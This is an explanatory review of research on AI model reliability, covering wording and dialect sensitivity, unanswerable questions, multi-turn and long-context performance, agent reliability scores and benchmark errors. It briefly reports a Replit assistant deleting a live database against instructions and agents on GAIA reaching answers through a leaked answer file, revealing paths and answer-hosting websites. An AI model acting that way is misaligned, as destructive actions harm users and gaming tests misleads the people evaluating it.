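*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, October 2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Terra handles differently written requests to an email assistant. Of the three benchmarks, one asked questions about stored emails, and the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, required the model to carry out tasks with software tools. The first row gives accuracy on the original requests, and the other rows give the change from that accuracy in points. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

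| Request | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect, such as a hint | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
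| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Casual requests had no significant effect, while formal ones reduced performance more than ungrammatical ones on both tool benchmarks. Writing that a person would consider careful can therefore still be unusual for a model. When indirect or formal requests caused failures, the model mostly left out required actions and rarely took wrong ones. A user might not notice the omissions, because the reply can still read well.

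The study made 42 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so about two could look significant by chance. Another language model rewrote the requests, and a program produced the dialect versions by applying documented grammatical rules. The researchers describe the dialect versions as stress tests, not samples of how people write.

Earlier results for weaker models were worse. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, that they had answered correctly in standard English. Their accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. Some of that drop could be ordinary variation between runs, because leaving out questions the models had first answered wrong meant that only lost answers were counted, not gained ones.

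*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites a collection of more than 13,000 dialect sentences from all 63 provinces of Vietnam, each paired with a standard version. Converting dialect into standard Vietnamese improved machine translation and the detection of positive or negative opinions, which suggests that dialect had been causing errors.

### Missing information and questions without an answer

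When a question has no answer, a model should decline to give one. Golsefid's study included five kinds of unanswerable question, made from the same school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the four models recognised them as unanswerable.

| Why the question has no answer | Share of cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It relies on invented evidence | 78–90% |
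| The value cannot be known yet | 36–74% |
| It concerns something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

The models usually flagged a missing number, but when the premise was impossible, most did the arithmetic anyway. Phi4-mini did best on these questions, although it was the weakest on ordinary problems. A model that objected to every question would score perfectly on this test, so evaluators also need to count how often a model objects to answerable questions.

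Training models to reason may make them less likely to decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that were unanswerable, underspecified, outdated or based on false premises. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average.

Models may have less trouble detecting unanswerable questions than acting on what they detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, but often fail to indicate this to the user. More recent models have similar lapses. In one example selected by Štefánik and colleagues, Qwen3.5 solved an olympiad problem in every run, but its success rate fell to 10% when mathematicians altered the problem so that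 it had no solution.

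## Long inputs and long conversations

Most benchmarks test models on one short, complete question at a time. Real requests are often longer and messier. Someone looking for a hotel in Lisbon may mention a budget in the second message and a dog in the fourth. Someone else may attach a long report and ask about a single figure.

Conversations and documents test different things. A conversation can spread a little information over many turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply, whereas a document can put a lot of information into a single message.

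### Splitting a request into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The first piece gives the goal, and each later piece adds one detail.

In one school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

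GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. At each turn it revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it lightly. The tested model was not told that more details would follow. It could answer at any turn and was scored only on its best answer.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions, running each instruction ten times in each of three conditions. The model received the original instruction, all its pieces as a list in one message, or the pieces turn by turn. The list controls for rewording. If a model does well on the list but badly turn by turn, the new wording can't be the reason.

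These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

When the pieces were listed in one message, scores across all models averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction. When the pieces were given turn by turn, scores fell by 39% on average. The researchers had already discarded instructions that scored much worse as a list, so the 95.1% is weak evidence of how models handle rewording in general. This filtering does make the comparison between the list and the conversation more trustworthy.

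More turns alone were not enough to lower scores. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not fall when they received a German document two sentences at a time and translated it as it arrived. New sentences don't change the earlier translation, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average doesn't show whether a model got worse on every run or only on some. Laban and colleagues therefore calculated two further measures from the ten scores for each instruction:

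aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model's ten captions for one table score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 75, 85, 90 and 90. The average is 60. The 90th percentile is 90 and the 10th is 20, so aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 70. A model that scored 60 on every run would have the same average, but an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 16% and more than doubled unreliability, from about 24 points to 50. Better models were more reliable than weaker ones when they received the whole instruction, but this advantage largely disappeared in conversation.

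On four of the six tasks, a run can only pass (100) or fail (0). A model that passes all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it passes only three, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability is also 100, so the fall in its success rate from 100% to 30% counts entirely as lost reliability. On these tasks, an average unreliability of 50 would mean that the model passed some runs and failed others on about half the instructions, not that its answers were half as good.

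Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversation than with complete instructions. For GPT-4o, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the original instruction all at once. When the model received the instruction over several turns, unreliability remained at about 30 points, even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. A small difference in an early reply can change every later message.

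### Why scores fall

Laban and colleagues identified four likely causes in the transcripts.

- **Answering too early.** On programming and mathematics, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average. Those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4.
- **Building on earlier wrong answers.** Models tended to patch an old attempt instead of starting again, so answers grew longer. Even fully correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the original instruction.
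- **Neglecting the middle of the conversation.** In summaries written after eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.
- **Writing too much.** On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. Long replies probably contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said.

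These patterns are correlations and may have other explanations. For example, problems that lead a model to answer early may also be harder. This concern applies less to the comparison of reply lengths, which uses runs of the same instruction.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, whereas splitting the instructions had lowered it by about 19. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands but fell by 13.3 on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often useful. A model's own replies therefore contribute to the problem, but deleting them all is not a general solution.

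Training may work better. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models to wait for missing details and then answer as they would if given everything at once. On mathematics, this recovered 75% to 100% of the lost accuracy, which suggests the models already had the necessary ability.

Users can also restate their request. In one of Laban and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the request arrived in pieces over several turns, 65.3 when the user repeated all previous details in every message, and 90.9 when all the pieces came in a single message. When a conversation goes wrong, it is usually better to start a new one with everything in one message.

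### Results on newer models

The models in the original study date from early 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, The Decoder reported in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li and colleagues ran the same instructions on GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost 13.7 points, and Grok 4.5, which lost 16.4. The older GPT-4o lost 19.3 in the same test. The two comparisons suggest the loss has shrunk by very roughly 15% to 30%. Li and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so their results don't show whether unreliability has also fallen.

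Some of the remaining difficulty comes from users who change what they want. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, wrote conversations in which the user adds details, corrects them, or moves on to a related task. Each kind of change happens twice, and the conversation always ends with the original benchmark question. These are GPT-5.5's results, in percent:

| What the user does | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
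|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole request at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrects details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 now loses little accuracy on school mathematics when the user adds details gradually, but it still loses accuracy when the user switches tasks. The results for search are harder to interpret. Accuracy was 46% when the user only added details and 57% when the user also made other changes, but with 100 questions, some of that difference may be chance.

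Some results partly reflect the limits of the test. GPT-5.1's score on software repair fell from 72% to zero when the user made all three kinds of change. Tack and colleagues attribute such collapses to models reaching the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching files.

### Are simulated users realistic?

The simulated users in these studies follow a narrow pattern. In Laban and colleagues' test, the user keeps supplying relevant details until the request is complete, whereas real people digress, misunderstand or give up. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also criticises current benchmarks for simulating users who all behave in much the same way. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 simulated conversations and found errors that affected the outcome in only about 2%. This shows that the simulation followed its rules, but not that real people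 behave as the simulated users do.

Revealing one detail at a time may seem especially artificial, so the researchers split 31 complex instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Even a single follow-up message can therefore cause much of this increase, at least when a request contains many details.

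People often leave things out of instructions. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators had to pass on complete instructions through a chat window and included everything only 34% of the time.

Laban and colleagues expect losses in real use to be larger than in their simulations. That is plausible for users who change their minds, but real users can also tell the model that its answer is wrong, which may help it recover. In the 2026 version of their paper, they describe the experiment as a stress test, not a direct measurement of conversations with real people. The 39% figure is good evidence that the tested models used the same information less well when it arrived gradually, but it does not estimate how often real conversations fail.

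### Finding and combining facts in long inputs

Laban and colleagues' conversations were under 20,000 tokens long, far shorter than current models can accept. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including earlier turns. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* both list a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

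In the simplest test of long inputs, evaluators hide one fact, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text, the "haystack". For example, they might put the sentence "Maria's office overlooks the Eiffel Tower" somewhere in 500 pages and ask "What does Maria's office overlook?" They vary the length of the text and the position of the fact, because older models often missed facts in the middle.

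This question is easy partly because it shares words with the sentence. "Who works in Paris?" is harder, because the model has to know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. NoLiMa, one of the benchmarks in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026), tests whether models can find information without matching words.

"How many employees work in Paris?" is even harder, because the model has to find every relevant fact and combine them. Suppose there are 20 such facts and the model has a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

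Models have quickly become better at finding facts in long inputs. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. With eight such requests and a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%, according to Anthropic figures in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. In September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the eight-request version at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million.

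Combining facts from a long input remains harder than finding individual ones. The GraphWalks test fills the input with links between points in a network. The model has to either list every point that links directly to a given point or follow links over several steps. Its F1 score rewards finding all the right points and penalises wrong ones. The website Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's technical report, gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 97.5 on direct links at a million tokens, but 79.4 on links over several steps.

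Task difficulty also affects performance when input length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

### Advertised and usable length

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it accepts, which may be more than it can use accurately. One way to define usable length is as the longest input at which a model keeps, for example, 90% of its accuracy on shorter inputs.

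This length depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra retains 96% of its accuracy on the eight-needle test between the two length ranges, so almost its whole window is usable for such searches. On the multi-step version of GraphWalks, Mythos 5's score falls from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, retaining 87%. Claude Opus 4.8's falls from 85.9 to 68.1, retaining 79%. Neither model meets the 90% standard at a million tokens, even though the baseline input is already very long.

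For many models, accuracy drops much sooner. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about documents and found that accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. It fell most on questions that required combining facts. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 scored 37.65%, less than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored at 32,000. GLM 4.6 also made up answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that did not exist.

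*LOCA-bench* (2026) found a similar early decline in agents. Most scored above 70% when the description of their working environment took up 8,000 tokens, but average accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. The gap between leading commercial models and open ones began to widen at around 32,000 tokens.

A larger context window can still help. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours each. It scored 4.4 to 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could save notes in files in both setups.

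When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, software often replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a program failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the model can therefore keep notes and search the earlier messages. The details remain available, but the model still has to recognise when to look them up.

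## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent takes many steps to finish a task and can make a mistake at any of them. Its mistakes can also do more damage than a chatbot's. If a chatbot misreads a refund policy, it gives a wrong answer, but an agent connected to the payment system may issue a refund by mistake.

### How errors build up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

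success rate = pⁿ.

If an agent must succeed at all 100 steps of a task and has an independent 99% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete nine tasks out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

Agents can often repair their mistakes, which this calculation does not account for. For example, a programming agent may see a test fail and correct the faulty line it wrote. If an agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

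An agent can repair a mistake only if it gets some sign that something went wrong and can still undo the action. An agent that misreads a date and books the wrong flight gets no error message. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Failures may also cluster in a few tasks. If an agent fails every step of one task in a hundred and no steps of the others, its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. Evaluators therefore have to run whole tasks to measure how many an agent completes.

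### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

In the final version of their Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, from simple lookups to problems that require several tools. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

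The researchers varied the conditions in four ways:

- **Repeated runs.** Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.
- **Reworded instructions.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task.
- **Injected faults.** Software deliberately made tools fail, with a probability of 0.2. The faults included timeouts, error messages and failed logins.
- **Altered tool formats.** The tools used different field names, date formats or response layouts.

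Fault injection tests whether an agent can recover from errors. If each tool call independently has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes ten calls has an 89% chance of at least one failure. An agent that gives up at the first error would fail most of its tasks. If the faults are temporary, allowing one retry cuts the chance that a given call ultimately fails to 4%, and allowing two cuts it to 0.8%.

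After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work. A separate language model checked the record for rule violations, such as an incorrect charge or a missing identity check.

### Four dimensions and one overall score

Rabanser and colleagues group their twelve measures into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

**Consistency** covers outcomes, actions and resources. The outcome score is the corrected one described earlier, which is 1 for a task if all runs succeed or all fail. The action score averages two comparisons between runs, one of how often each type of action occurs and one of their order. If an agent searches, reads and books on one run, but reads, searches and books on the next, the first comparison scores 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes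 two edits to three actions. The resource score falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more. If the standard deviation of each is a quarter of its average, the score is about 0.78.

**Robustness** is the share of normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded. The researchers calculate a share for each of these three conditions, cap each at 1 and average them.

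**Predictability** concerns the agent's stated confidence. The study reports calibration and discrimination separately, but the overall score uses only 1 minus the Brier score, which reflects both.

These three dimensions have equal weight:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

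A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare but severe harm. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks and no violations on the rest would have a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its average to about 0.85.

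The safety score has the same weakness even when reported separately. An agent that causes low-severity harm on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A company would need to see the number of severe violations as well.

### Answers leaking into the test

While preparing the final version, the researchers found three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers. Princeton explains on its tracker that a file in a folder the agent could access contained the correct answer to each task. The paths to attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the agent was taking a known test. In many cases, agents also went directly to websites that hosted copies of the answers.

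The team removed the answers from the files and the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. It also repaired faults that had made tasks harder than intended, such as a missing software component that had caused agents to fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

Leaks and broken tools can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy. If a broken tool in the test makes an agent fail every spreadsheet task on every run, the agent gets a perfect outcome-consistency score for those tasks.

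Wrong answer keys distort reliability measurements in a different way. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, predictability and safety scores were better on the sound tasks for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task and is confident that it did looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Results by dimension

The tracker gives these scores for the 15 agents across both benchmarks:

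| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Steady use of resources | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
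| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The median outcome consistency of 0.70 is low. With five runs per task, it means between 31% and 47% of tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

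Agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. Eight of the 15 lost no measurable accuracy when tools failed, but the median agent lost 13% of its accuracy after rewording. This may be because a failed tool usually produces an error message, while nothing alerts an agent that has misread its instructions. The tool faults may also have been too easy to handle. The researchers note that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

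Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has worsened in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing, so its stated confidence would barely help identify the fifth of its work that was wrong.

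The newest models also break fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The median agent's violations had an average severity of 0.53, or about medium.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

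The tracker's 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The two scales are hard to compare because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and every agent scores at least 0.84 on it, which raises even weak agents' overall scores. The least reliable agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score, while the most reliable falls 0.13 short, less than half as much.

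Reliability also tends to rise with accuracy. The correlation between them is 0.92, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. Within that group, though, higher accuracy did not go with higher reliability. The most reliable agent was right 74.6% of the time, while three of the others were right about 80% of the time.

Some of Rabanser and colleagues' measures depend on raw accuracy, although they describe them as independent of it. For example, an agent that always states its true average success rate as its confidence has a Brier component of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The difference comes entirely from accuracy, because in both cases the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

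Overconfidence creates a stronger link between accuracy and the Brier component. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task scores 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, although it judges itself the same way in both cases. The tracker's weakest agents seem to fit this pattern. The one with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.43, but it would have scored 0.86 by stating 16.7% confidence every time. Only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by always stating their own average accuracy.

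In a straight-line fit across the 15 agents, predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in overall reliability as accuracy increases. Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs can't score below 0.64 on this measure.

The overlap weakens the claim that the score is separate from accuracy. It also supports the claim that reliability has lagged, because if some of the gain in the overall score is a by-product of higher accuracy, the remaining gain is even smaller. The claim about lagging reliability applies best to open-ended tasks like GAIA's and to discrimination, and least to calibration and rule-breaking, which have clearly improved.

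### Is reliability just capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability, because capability guarantees reliability only in a model that is always right. They compare this with fairness: a classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more of them for one group than for another. They expect models to keep making mistakes, because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

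They also argue that agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users, and the tracker's results support this. One agent with 50.3% accuracy kept 96% of it after rewording, while another with 52.8% kept only 76%. Choosing by accuracy alone would favour the second agent, which is more sensitive to wording.

A related objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. An agent that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each measure differently or leave it out. That is reasonable, but it means no single ranking can suit every purpose.

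### Longer tasks or higher success rates

The more reliable an agent has to be, the shorter the tasks it can be given. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, not how long the model works.

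The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success.

METR originally estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of up to 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success, but only 25 minutes with 80% success, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The task length at 80% was less than a fifth of that at 50%.

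The simple model of accumulating errors predicts a smaller difference. If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. One likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise the tasks it always completes could delegate them without shortening them.

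METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, the human time needed for tasks that a model completes 99% of the time, though many users would care about it more than the 50% and 80% horizons. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's success curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but the shape of the curve is uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small change in the success rate can move it by many minutes.

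*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that the best models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a week is the 50% horizon and GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still applies, the 80% horizon would be about one working day. This is only a rough guess, because both the models and the tasks have changed.

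The horizons are also uncertain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is less uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

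Company data suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter in everyday work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons at 80% success are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal reports an adjusted estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI. If these figures are right, requiring 80% success instead of about half shortens the tasks OpenAI's agents can handle from hours to minutes.

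Naam calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, which METR did not measure itself, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. One extrapolation puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, more than three times the rough guess of one working day based on METR's November results. Part of the gap between the extrapolated and internal horizons may therefore come from the extrapolation.

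Everyday tasks are also less tidy than METR's, which have clear instructions and answers that software can check. Some tasks that employees assign may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were like that, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

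## From benchmark scores to real use

A model that scores 95% on a benchmark may succeed on far fewer than 95% of the requests people bring to it, and sometimes on more. Reading the score as a success rate in use depends on four premises:

1. The answer key is right.
2. The grader accepts what users would accept and rejects what they would reject.
3. The test inputs resemble real ones.
4. People use the model the way the test does.

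A benchmark's validity is how well its scores support the conclusion someone draws from them. Medical exam questions may validly show which of two models knows more medicine, but not whether either would help a patient. A score from one run per question also doesn't show whether the model would get the same questions right again.

### Wrong answer keys

People who write benchmarks make mistakes. One question in SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, states that you had 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags of cookies you have. The answer key gives 2.

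Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high. Suppose the key is wrong for five of 100 questions and a model scores 95. The model may have answered all 95 sound questions correctly, or it may have matched the wrong answers on the faulty five and missed five of the 95 sound questions, which is one in 19.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to separate model errors from benchmark errors. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, many of which developers had largely abandoned because leading models already scored well. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible.

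| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Key corrected | Average errors per model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 → 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 → 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 → 15.0 |

Faulty questions therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP, half of those on GSM8K and few of those on Winograd. The GSM8K sample did not have unusually many faulty questions. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes a later cleaned version of the whole test that keeps only 1,209 of its 1,319 problems.

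The models still made real errors on the cleaned version of GSM8K. None got all 274 problems right, though DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini missed only one each. Some errors followed patterns that the faulty questions had helped to hide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first one in more than 85% of cases.

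This way of cleaning mostly finds mistakes that lowered scores, because nobody inspects a question when every model agrees with its wrong key. A revision can lower scores as well as raise them. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised set of short factual questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower than on the original, while o4-mini scored higher.

Some of the platinum sets are also small. A model that makes no errors on 100 questions could still plausibly fail 3% of the time.

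### Easy questions in 2026

The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested are now nearly two years old. The closest recent test of simple tasks is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It has 544 prompts that most people can solve in a minute or so, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers measured accuracy on a single attempt and estimated how often a model would succeed on all 16 attempts at a family, four at each variant.

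| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

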